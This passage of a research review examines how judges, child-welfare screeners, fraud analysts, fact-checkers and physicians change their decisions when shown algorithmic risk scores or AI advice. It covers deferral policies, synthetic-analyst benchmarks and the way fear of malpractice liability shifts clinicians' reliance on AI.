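The trial may also have understated the effect, because the same judges saw the printout in some cases and not in others. A judge who has read many printouts may learn which facts raise a score and give them more weight even in cases without a printout. Comparing the two groups of cases would then miss part of the printout's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate how judges' biases can distort the measured effect of a score.

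*Triage Score* (2026) draws on a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision about release from written files, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the files, so they have almost all the information the judges had. This makes it easier to tell why a judge departs from the score, because the defendant's manner in court can't have influenced her.

### Drifting back to old habits

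Judges' reactions can also fade. Stevenson's study of the Kentucky law found that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but judges gradually returned to their previous habits. Albright's 15-point increase is compatible with this, because it is an average over about two years and could combine a larger early effect with a smaller later one.

Virginia's judges also appeared to use the score less over time. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges didn't find it useful, and their other results make this plausible. Even the tool that Stevenson and Doleac built themselves under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Both tools could still sort many people into higher and lower risk, but an experienced judge may have been able to do much of that without them.

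Judges might also return to money bail, even if the recommendations are good, because most of the mistakes they can see are cases in which they were too lenient. If a judge follows a lenient recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, she may well hear about it. But if she requires money and he stays in jail because he can't pay, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved. Neither the Kentucky nor the Virginia researchers tested this explanation.

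Judges can also follow the tool more closely for a time. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before facing re-election, judges became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

Judges' responses to a recommendation can change over time, which is a problem for a developer who refits a policy soon after launch. In Kentucky, the first few months of data would have overstated how closely judges later followed the recommendation. In a county with elected judges, the best time to collect data might depend on the election calendar.

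### Some people override well and most don't

Overriding a risk score helps only if the person knows something the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges have such knowledge. Their data come from one American city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

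Overrides are easier to evaluate in bail than in sentencing. The law allowed these bail judges to detain a defendant only because of his risk of misconduct, so it is fair to grade them on how well they predicted it. A sentencing judge who spares a 19-year-old may know that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that this reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too. If they are right, some of the apparent mistakes in the city were deliberate.

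The best 10% of judges earned their record on cases in which they chose to disagree with the algorithm. If a court deferred difficult cases to them, the system would choose the cases, perhaps because its predictions in those cases were uncertain. A judge who notices when a confident prediction is wrong won't necessarily do well on cases where either outcome is about equally likely. The study also compares judges with the algorithm, not with their own earlier decisions, so it doesn't show whether having the algorithm made their decisions better or worse.

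A software fault caused Allegheny County's risk-scoring tool to show call screeners wrong scores on some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the tool had changed screeners' decisions, but that they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In another paper on the same fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova report that screeners' decisions agreed more closely with the tool's assessments after its launch.

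Screeners could have produced this result without recognising the errors. Even a screener who never looked at the score would disagree with it more often when it was wrong, because her judgment and a correct score both reflect the family's real situation. The closer agreement after launch suggests that screeners took the tool into account, so the wrong scores probably swayed some decisions, but far fewer than if screeners had followed the tool blindly.

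Screeners may also find it easier to resist a wrong score caused by a software fault than an ordinary prediction error. The screener knows what the caller said and the tool doesn't, so a faulty score is likely to conflict with something she has heard. The British breast-screening readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had missed had no such extra information, because they and the AI looked at the same images.

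*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* says that in the Allegheny study, after the tool was introduced, a larger share of the families whom screeners referred for investigation went on to receive services. The report presents this as a sign that people and the tool did better together than either did alone, but the evidence is too weak to show that. The share would also rise if screeners had become stricter and stopped referring doubtful cases, including some that involved children who needed help.

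### Workers who look where the score doesn't

Two studies suggest that child-welfare workers can make up for some of a tool's weaknesses. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with those the tool would have made alone. The screeners referred Black and white children for investigation at more similar rates than the tool would have. The comparison shows the value of keeping people in charge, but it doesn't show how the tool changed the screeners' decisions, because it doesn't include any they made before they had the tool.

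*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) that gave some child-protection workers access to an algorithm while they decided which reports to investigate. The trial compared workers with and without the algorithm, which Cheng and colleagues didn't do. Access reduced hospital admissions linked to maltreatment, especially among disadvantaged groups, and admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The agency also placed fewer Black children under surveillance.

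This is the strongest evidence of benefit from any of the risk scores discussed here, because Grimon and Mills measured injuries to children and not just how often workers agreed with the tool. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm helped by leading them to pay more attention to complementary information, presumably details of the report that the score didn't cover. In Grimon and Mills's simulations, combining workers and the algorithm worked better than automating the decision.

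If that explanation is right, the algorithm changed what the workers looked at. A deferral model fitted to their old decisions would then have underestimated how well they could do with the algorithm's help, and would have given the algorithm too many cases. The change depended on workers seeing the algorithm's output. If a deferral system hid the prediction, they wouldn't know what the algorithm had already covered.

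It isn't clear why this algorithm had better results than Virginia's. One reason may be that it was designed for the workers' own goal, finding children in danger, whereas Virginia's judges also cared about what an offender deserved. The workers may also have had more useful information of their own to add.

### Why the forecasts missed

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from records of past bail decisions that an algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime, as Albright reports. Alternatively, it could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, as Stevenson and Doleac report. Virginia's courts, which used a risk score for sentencing instead of bail, saw neither kind of improvement.

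The forecast assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions. Albright describes arrangements ranging from judges with no algorithm, through judges who see predictions with or without recommendations, to decisions made automatically by rule. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the first arrangement with the last, but courts adopted the ones in between, in which judges see the algorithm's output and then decide.

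Forecasts of how much judges would gain from an algorithm also counted it as a mistake when a judge released a risky defendant and jailed a safer one. But if the judge was lenient because the risky defendant was 19, a better prediction won't change her mind. Stevenson and Doleac therefore argue that these forecasts overestimate how often judges mispredict, and so how much an algorithm would help them. They also considered whether prison had made high-risk offenders more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. But the evidence indicated that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

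Assuming that judges will decide as they did before also gives an inaccurate forecast. For Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants, the forecast would be 31% with lenient bail under that assumption and 100% under full compliance. The actual figure was about 46%. The state couldn't have predicted from earlier decisions where between 31% and 100% the rate would fall, because judges had made those decisions without recommendations.

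Kentucky could have reached 100% by releasing these defendants automatically, as a deferral system would. Its judges would then have seen only the high-risk 10% of cases. Both before and after the law, they gave lenient bail to about 16% of defendants who scored 14 points, but they were also seeing lower-scoring defendants at the time. A judge who saw only high-risk defendants might start to think of 14 points as mild, or she might assume that anyone who wasn't released automatically must be dangerous.

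## Do fraud analysts and fact-checkers work differently when a model screens their cases?

Fraud analysts see only the purchases that a model couldn't settle, so their work is much closer to deferral than that of bail judges, who see every defendant whatever their risk score. The evidence on how professional analysts react is limited, because the two experiments described here used the same three people. A far larger experiment on fact-checking gives more precise estimates, but its participants were members of the public.

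### Inside a fraud-review queue

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud review at a large online retailer. A model gives each purchase a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves purchases that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review those in between, along with some purchases that the retailer's own rules pick out. They check details such as the addresses, the device and the card's history. Then they approve the purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer.

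When a model selects which purchases an analyst reviews, she may spend less time on each one because the model's score already sums up much of what she would look for. She may decline more readily, since the purchases she sees are riskier than most. She may also escalate less often if the score makes her more confident in her own judgment.

Her agreement with the score is harder to define. The retailer chose not to act on any score in the band, so a score of 560 is not a recommendation to approve or refuse. An analyst could still rely on the score by treating 610 as a warning and 510 as reassurance.

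### Three analysts, two experiments

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professional analysts to review past purchases from the band, first without the model's score and then with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the same set of purchases, but gave each analyst only purchases she hadn't seen. Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, employed most of the first team and part of the second, which also included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University.

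In the first experiment, half of the sampled purchases were fraudulent. In the second, the fraud rate was the real 15%, and analysts could escalate cases.

| | 2021, no score | 2021, score | 2022, no score | 2022, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases reviewed | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Frauds declined | 36% | 25% | 49% | 49% |
| Legitimate purchases declined | 16% | 20% | 19% | 12% |
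| Escalated | Not allowed | Not allowed | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Seconds per purchase | 60 | 45 | 79 | 51 |

The analysts were less accurate with the score in one experiment and more accurate in the other. Discriminability (d′) fell from about 0.6 to 0.2 in the first and rose from about 0.9 to 1.2 in the second. Because the experiments used so few purchases, the margin of error on each change is roughly half a unit, so either could be due to chance. The signal-detection criterion rose by only about 0.1 in both.

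The analysts worked faster with the score, but the times in the second experiment overstate the gain. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalated purchase to represent the senior analyst's work. This penalty accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds without the score and 13 of the 51 seconds with it, so the analysts' own reviewing time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. Most of the saving came from analysts deciding more purchases themselves instead of escalating them.

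The score may not have caused the fall in declined purchases from 22% to 17%, because the analysts always worked without the score first, then with it, and finally with explanations of it. The share they declined kept falling, to between 12% and 16% in the explanation stages. It was about 13% even when the "explanations" were irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an IP address. Such details gave the analysts no good reason to approve more purchases, so they may have grown more lenient as the experiment went on.

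Explanations also made the analysts more confident without detectably improving their decisions. The analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score, 24% with it and 27–36% with genuine explanations. A retailer that surveyed its analysts about the software would therefore get a misleading picture of how much it helped.

The better accuracy in the second experiment was worth little money. With the score, analysts turned away fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price and a wrongly declined purchase as costing 0.8 times the price. On that basis, mistakes lost 9.5% of possible revenue without the score and 8.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

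These experiments provide better evidence about the effect of the message than about the effect of the screening. All of the purchases came from the review queue, including those the analysts judged without a score, and the analysts already used the system at work. Their "no score" decisions were therefore not the unassisted decisions that a deferral model assumes.

Analysts may hardly adjust to the fraud rate in their queue. Without a score, they declined about 26% of purchases when half were fraudulent and 22% when 15% were. They seem to have brought their usual expectations of the review band with them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that such expectations may have hurt performance in the first experiment. If so, when a retailer narrows its band, the fraud rate in the queue could change much faster than its analysts' habits. In ordinary work, though, analysts get regular feedback from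 their managers, which they did not get in either experiment.

### Other alert queues

Anti-money-laundering analysts at banks work through a similar queue. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), they must quickly decide whether an alert has an innocent explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported as suspicious activity. Alerts are numerous and many are false, so the conditions resemble those that led clinicians to distrust sepsis alerts. But this description of the job doesn't show how a model changes analysts' judgments.

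*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) is a field study in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. The analysts used to gather evidence from several systems by hand. The researchers built an AI companion that gathers it and drafts a report, but the analyst still decides. Two researchers working in the centre tried it first and refined it until they were comfortable relying on its output to close alerts. Experienced analysts then had access to it for four months.

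This arrangement could change analysts' judgments even without a score or recommendation, because an analyst who reads a finished draft may not look for evidence it leaves out. Such an effect is hard to isolate in this study because analysts chose whether to use the companion. If they used it mainly on routine alerts, those alerts would differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to the AI. The same problem arose with the German radiologists, who were free to choose when to use AI.

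### Fifty analysts who don't exist

Developers of deferral methods need far more human decisions than three analysts can supply. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two suitable public datasets of real decisions by several experts, one of 4,374 chest X-rays and one of 1,471 tweets. The researchers, most of them at Feedzai, therefore built a fraud dataset with 50 synthetic analysts.

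The cases are applications to open a bank account, from an existing dataset of a million artificial records modelled on real ones. A model scores each application and flags the riskiest for review, and the system accepts the rest. A formula then produces each analyst's decision by starting from the correct answer and sometimes flipping it:

P(reject, if legitimate) = σ(β₀ − αv)

P(accept, if fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + αv)

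v = (w·x + w_M·M) / √(w·w + w_M²)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's basic error rates, x holds the details of the application, and the weights w determine which details sway her. M is the model's score, rescaled to be zero at the model's threshold. The weight w_M sets how much the score sways her compared with everything else, and α sets how strongly the total affects her errors. If α is positive and w_M is negative, a high score makes her more likely to reject an application, whether or not it is fraudulent.

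Suppose β₀ and β₁ are both −2, so that an analyst errs on 12% of legitimate applications and 12% of fraudulent ones. A high score that makes αv equal to −0.5 raises her wrongful rejections to 18% and cuts her missed frauds to 8%. In log odds, her hits and false alarms both rise by 0.5. In this formula, the score can shift her criterion on an application but cannot make her look less carefully. FiFAR includes "model agreeing" analysts, whom the score sways heavily, but none who stop checking when the score looks reassuring.

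The synthetic analysts also react to the score the same way under every deferral policy. An analyst who starts to receive only the riskiest applications keeps the same β₀, β₁ and weights.

A benchmark like this can show whether a method works when analysts differ in skill, fairness and reliance on the model, and can each take a limited number of cases. It can also expose a method that fails even when people behave predictably. But it can't show how strongly real analysts follow a score, because the developers chose that strength. To find how strong a reaction a method can tolerate, a researcher could make β₀ depend on the share of applications that the analyst receives, then increase the effect until the method fails. The size of the effect in real analysts would still be unknown.

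A second Feedzai-led study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. It tested a deferral method on teams of nine synthetic fraud analysts, and the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% relative to simpler methods. The method estimates each analyst's chance of being right and can account for the model's score if analysts see it. This is better than ignoring the score, but the estimates still come from decisions made under one way of assigning cases.

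### Fact-checking with a fallible AI

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how people's accuracy changed under several policies. They recruited 3,501 American adults online, in two groups, to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. They learned the right answer after each statement.

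The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its output so that, of the statements shown with a 70% chance of being true, about 70% were true. On its own, the AI would have judged 73.3% of the statements correctly.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as the AI. They were right 62% of the time when the AI was completely unsure, at 50%, but would have done better by copying it when it was confident.

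### One curve for every policy

The method depends on a curve, V(x), which gives the share of correct answers when people see an AI probability of x. Economists call such a quantity a sufficient statistic because it contains everything the designer needs to know about people's behaviour. The designer doesn't have to know whether a low point on the curve comes from laziness, distrust or bad arithmetic.

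Her first step is to estimate the curve by showing people the AI's probability on many statements and recording how often they are right at each value. She then compares V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false". The best available accuracy at each probability is

W(x) = max { V(x), x, 1 − x }

In this experiment, people did better than the AI on statements between about 33% and 69%, so the best policy gave people those statements and let the AI decide the rest. The policy's expected accuracy is the average of W(x) over all the statements.

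The same curve can forecast how accurate people will be under a policy that hides the AI's predictions. Suppose the AI passes on only the cases it rates 40% to 67% likely to be true and decides the rest itself. Of the cases passed on, 57% are true. If people know only that figure, the curve predicts that their accuracy will be V(57%), or 64%. The policy therefore affects the forecast by changing how many of the cases people expect to be true, an effect that learning to defer leaves out.

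Agarwal and colleagues calculate how much this can matter under a policy where the AI labels as true every statement it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, then passes on the rest without its predictions. People who know this should become more inclined to answer "false". Their expected accuracy on the remaining statements is 61.2% if they judge as they did before, but 65.3% according to the curve. The experiment didn't include this policy, so both figures are forecasts.

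All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys, not on its wording or the range of cases behind the number. The assumption would fail badly if people and the AI relied on the same evidence. Here their judgments were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.20), perhaps because people could search the web and the AI couldn't. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray share much more of their evidence, so forecasts from this kind of curve may be less accurate in a hospital.

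### Five policies put to the test

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. The accuracy figures combine their answers with the AI's expected accuracy on any statements it decided itself.

| Who decides | What people see | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing from the AI except the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
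| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the average for the statements passed on | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 74.7% when the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest without seeing its predictions. Showing people the predictions as well added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. The predictions for these statements were close to 50%, so they contained little that people could use.

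The forecasts were good, but people without AI help did better than the curve implied, probably because the statements on which the AI is confident are also easier for people. This breaks the assumption, although only by a point or two.

The fourth policy also allows a test of whether screening itself changes people's judgments. Participants saw the AI's probability under both the second and fourth policies, but the fourth removed all the confident cases. If their removal had made people more suspicious or more careless, the curve measured on the full mix would have given the wrong forecast. Using second-stage data for the curve, Agarwal and colleagues forecast overall accuracy of 74.8% and observed 74.9%. People handled about 45% of the statements, so a change in their accuracy of more than about 1.5 percentage points would probably have shown up.

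That is encouraging for deferral, but with only eight statements, participants had little time to notice that the easy ones were missing. They also had no habits from years of checking a full queue. And they saw a calibrated probability for every statement, which gave them most of the information they might otherwise have tried to infer from the fact that the statement was sent to them.

### Less effort when the AI is sure

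When participants could see the AI's probability, they spent about 40% less time on statements it rated near 100% than on those it rated near 50%. Some of that gap would exist without the AI, because statements rated near 100% are easier. When similar statements were compared with the probability shown and hidden, seeing it saved participants 7 seconds on statements rated above 75%, about 4 seconds on those rated below 25%, and only 1 second on those in between. Without it, they spent an average of 48 seconds per statement. They also searched less when they could see the probability.

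Searching less is sensible when a reliable source already gives a confident answer, and the drop in searching did little harm. The researchers estimated how often participants would have been right using only what they had found themselves. This rate fell by 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated below 25% and barely changed on the others. Professionals may cut back more. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which more precise AI assessments reduced recruiters' effort by almost 40%.

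If people do worse than a confident AI whose prediction they can see, they must be giving it too little weight relative to their own view. That could mean they distrust the AI or trust themselves too much. In this case it was mostly overconfidence. When participants said a statement was certainly false, they were wrong 29% of the time.

The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to each source of evidence, measured in log odds. If the two sources are independent, the correct weight for each is 1. Participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Suppose that half of all statements are true, a participant's search suggests a 30% chance that this one is, and the AI's estimate is 80%. Giving both sources a weight of 1 yields 63%, so she should answer "true", but the estimated weights yield 44%, so she answers "false".

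Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists in the earlier chest X-ray study, by contrast, gave their own readings about the right weight and the AI far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. This is only a guess, because the tasks also differed, but it is a good reason not to predict fraud analysts' reactions from those of amateurs.

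### A better AI and the same people

The August 2026 version of the paper applies the curve to a stronger AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which was right about 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, but their help would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. Flaws in the dataset also limit how well it can measure a model this accurate. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the dataset.

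No one judged any statements with Sol's help. The forecast assumes that a person who sees "60%" from Sol would do as well as people who saw "60%" from GPT-4o in 2024. But GPT-4o's confidence in those statements was low partly because it couldn't look anything up. If Sol can't settle a statement even after searching the web, a person may not be able to settle it by searching either.

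## Does fear of blame make experts follow AI or overrule it?

When participants in the fact-checking experiment misjudged a statement, they lost 35 cents and a slightly better chance of winning a prize. A radiologist who misses bleeding in a patient's brain may face a lawsuit, and the jury may hear that an AI had flagged the scan. The AI's output can therefore change the consequences she faces for a mistake, as well as what she believes about the patient.

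### How blame moves a threshold

Let p be the chance that a patient is ill, C_FN the cost of missing the illness and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If the doctor sends the patient home, her average loss is p × C_FN. If she orders more tests, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. Tests are the better choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Fear of blame can make a doctor more cautious about patients whose scans an AI has flagged and less cautious about those whose scans it has cleared. Suppose she considers missing an illness 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so she orders tests whenever the chance of illness exceeds 10%. If she misses an illness after the AI flagged the scan, a lawyer could accuse her of ignoring a warning. She might then treat a miss as 19 times as bad, which lowers her threshold to 5%. If the AI cleared the scan, she could point out that it missed the illness too. She might then treat a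 miss as only 4 times as bad, which raises her threshold to 20%.

This effect is separate from what she learns about the patient from the AI's output. Suppose that, after taking a flag into account, she puts the chance of illness at 7%. At the original costs, ordering tests would lose 0.93 on average and sending the patient home 0.63, but she orders tests to protect herself. If the AI clears another scan and she still puts the chance of illness at 15%, she sends that patient home, although tests would have a lower average loss (0.85 against 1.35). Her criterion moves in opposite directions on the two scans, while her d′ stays the same.

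Both shifts make her agree with the AI more often. But she could overrule more of its clearances if jurors, employers and the public mainly blamed doctors for trusting an AI that turned out to be wrong. Her penalty for a miss after a clearance would then be more than 9.

### Missing what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, led by Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used an AI, whether the AI had found the problem and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

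In the brain-bleed case, jurors who heard nothing about AI sided with the patient a little over 56% of the time. That fell to 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The increase in blame when the AI had found the bleed was therefore about three times as large as the reduction when it had missed it.

These figures imply smaller shifts than those in the invented example. If the weight the doctor gives a miss is proportional to her chance of losing in court, a weight of 9 becomes about 12 after a flag and 8 after a clearance. Her threshold would be about 8% on flagged scans and 11% on cleared ones. The real shifts may be even smaller, since part of that weight comes from things that don't depend on the AI, such as her distress at having harmed someone.

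Bernstein suggests that people treat AI as magic and assume it gets everything right. Hindsight may also contribute. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Berlin as saying that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing an abnormality once someone has pointed it out to them. An AI's mark may be more damaging, because it shows that the abnormality was detectable before the harm occurred.

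Jurors became more sympathetic to the doctor when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and jurors knew what share of the scans it clears contain one, only a third sided with the patient. By the same calculation, this would raise the doctor's threshold on cleared scans to about 16%. Publicising error rates could therefore make doctors less afraid to overrule the AI when it flags a scan, but more willing to accept its judgment when it clears one.

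Jurors also care about how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag for a brain bleed. When she read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she read it first without the AI and then again with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of forming her own opinion first from the effect of looking twice. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), it is unknown whether reading twice helps the radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too.

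### Rejecting advice about treatment

An AI's flag on a scan pushes the radiologist towards one answer, but its advice about treatment can conflict with normal practice. Price and colleagues warned in 2019 that the law might discourage doctors from following unusual advice, even if it was good. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with about 2,000 American adults.

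Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

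Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whom the courts themselves appoint. The average ratings were:

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
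|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's reasonableness rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who followed the AI's advice to give the high dose seemed slightly more reasonable than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. The later experiment found no reliable difference between those two doctors in any group.

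Tobia and colleagues predicted that jurors would favour following AI more strongly as it became more common. But among Americans, the AI's agreement added 0.42 points in 2023, about a third as much as in the earlier survey. The true fall may be smaller, because the two surveys worded the question slightly differently and excluded many people (about a third of respondents in the first and nearly half of the Americans in the second). Still, the results don't suggest that the incentive to follow AI has strengthened.

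The scenario also favours the AI because the treatment always failed, so doctors who rejected the AI's advice had rejected correct advice. Jurors may have been punishing them for that, but a real doctor doesn't know in advance whether the AI is right.

A doctor can also avoid a lawsuit by preventing harm. Suppose juries would find her liable in 30% of cases where she followed the AI and harmed a patient, and in 50% of cases where she overruled it and harmed one. Overruling the AI would still reduce her legal risk if it cut the chance of harm by more than 40%. Tobia and colleagues make the same point without figures, and note that their experiment measures only the risk of liability once harm has occurred.

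### What clinicians fear and what courts have decided

Radiologists have good reason to think about lawsuits. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports an estimate that a radiologist faces one claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Berlin's older figures from Illinois showed that most suits against radiologists were for missed diagnoses. Liability therefore mainly penalizes misses, which makes radiologists more cautious even without AI.

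Experts who use AI also worry about being responsible for a system they can't inspect. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* and describe them as feeling ethically, professionally and legally responsible for protecting patients from harmful AI outputs. In *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*, Medical Economics reports that researchers warn of a "no-win" position, in which physicians have to rely on tools they may not understand and still take the blame.

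But doctors may misjudge who would get the blame. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often name developers and institutions. A doctor who expects the developer to share the blame may overestimate how far a jury would excuse her for accepting a wrong clearance.

Court decisions offer little guidance. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that there was essentially no case law on liability for medical AI when Price and colleagues wrote their analysis. In 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still describe the number of real negligence cases as insufficient. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains that most malpractice cases are settled outside the public record, which is one reason researchers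 use invented cases. Mock verdicts may still matter in a settlement, because both sides bargain based on what they think a jury would do. But the mock jurors did not hear experts from each side, as real jurors would.

### Changing who is responsible

To find out whether blame changes an expert's decisions, researchers have to vary the expert's responsibility and measure how she uses the AI, which studies of jurors don't do. Such experiments are rare. In one, reported in Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam.

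The physicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the two differed. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group, called "dynamic," got reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. The control group got no statement about responsibility.

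Full responsibility made almost no difference, with 59.6% of final diagnoses correct compared with 59.2% in the control group. The most likely reason is that physicians already assume they are responsible. Those who shared responsibility agreed with the AI more and revised more of their diagnoses, as the formula predicts for experts who have an excuse. Their accuracy was only 49.6%, though the drop could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well.

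The dynamic group was right 71.7% of the time, significantly more than the control group. It revised about as many diagnoses as the group with shared responsibility, so it must have done better mainly because of which diagnoses it changed. But its reminders differed in timing as well as message, so they may have worked by making people stop and think, regardless of who was to blame.

Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them could harm a patient or face a lawsuit. Liu and Wu also didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. The study gives some evidence that sharing blame increases reliance on AI, but it can't show how much real liability would increase it.

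### Having to answer for a decision

People can feel accountable without any threat of a lawsuit, for example when they expect to explain their decision to a supervisor. Psychologists studying automation in the 1990s hoped feeling accountable would make people check a machine's output. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested this on two groups of participants in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* and found less automation bias among those who felt accountable.

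In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Those who said they felt accountable did better, but this may be because careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more instruments. In a later laboratory study, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may respond less than other people because they already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them.

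Accountability may also make people harder on algorithms than on human advisers. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, argue that people examine advice more critically when they are held more accountable, and so pay more attention to an adviser's imperfect record. Since people tend to punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes, a high but imperfect accuracy rate should then do less to increase their reliance on an algorithm. This would lead to more overruling, the opposite of the effect predicted from the AI penalty in the mock trials.

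A tool's recommendation can protect public officials from blame for an unpopular decision. Albright argues that it did so when Kentucky's judges set money bail less often. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises the concern that a computer system may weaken its users' sense of responsibility, particularly if they see the system as a legitimate authority.

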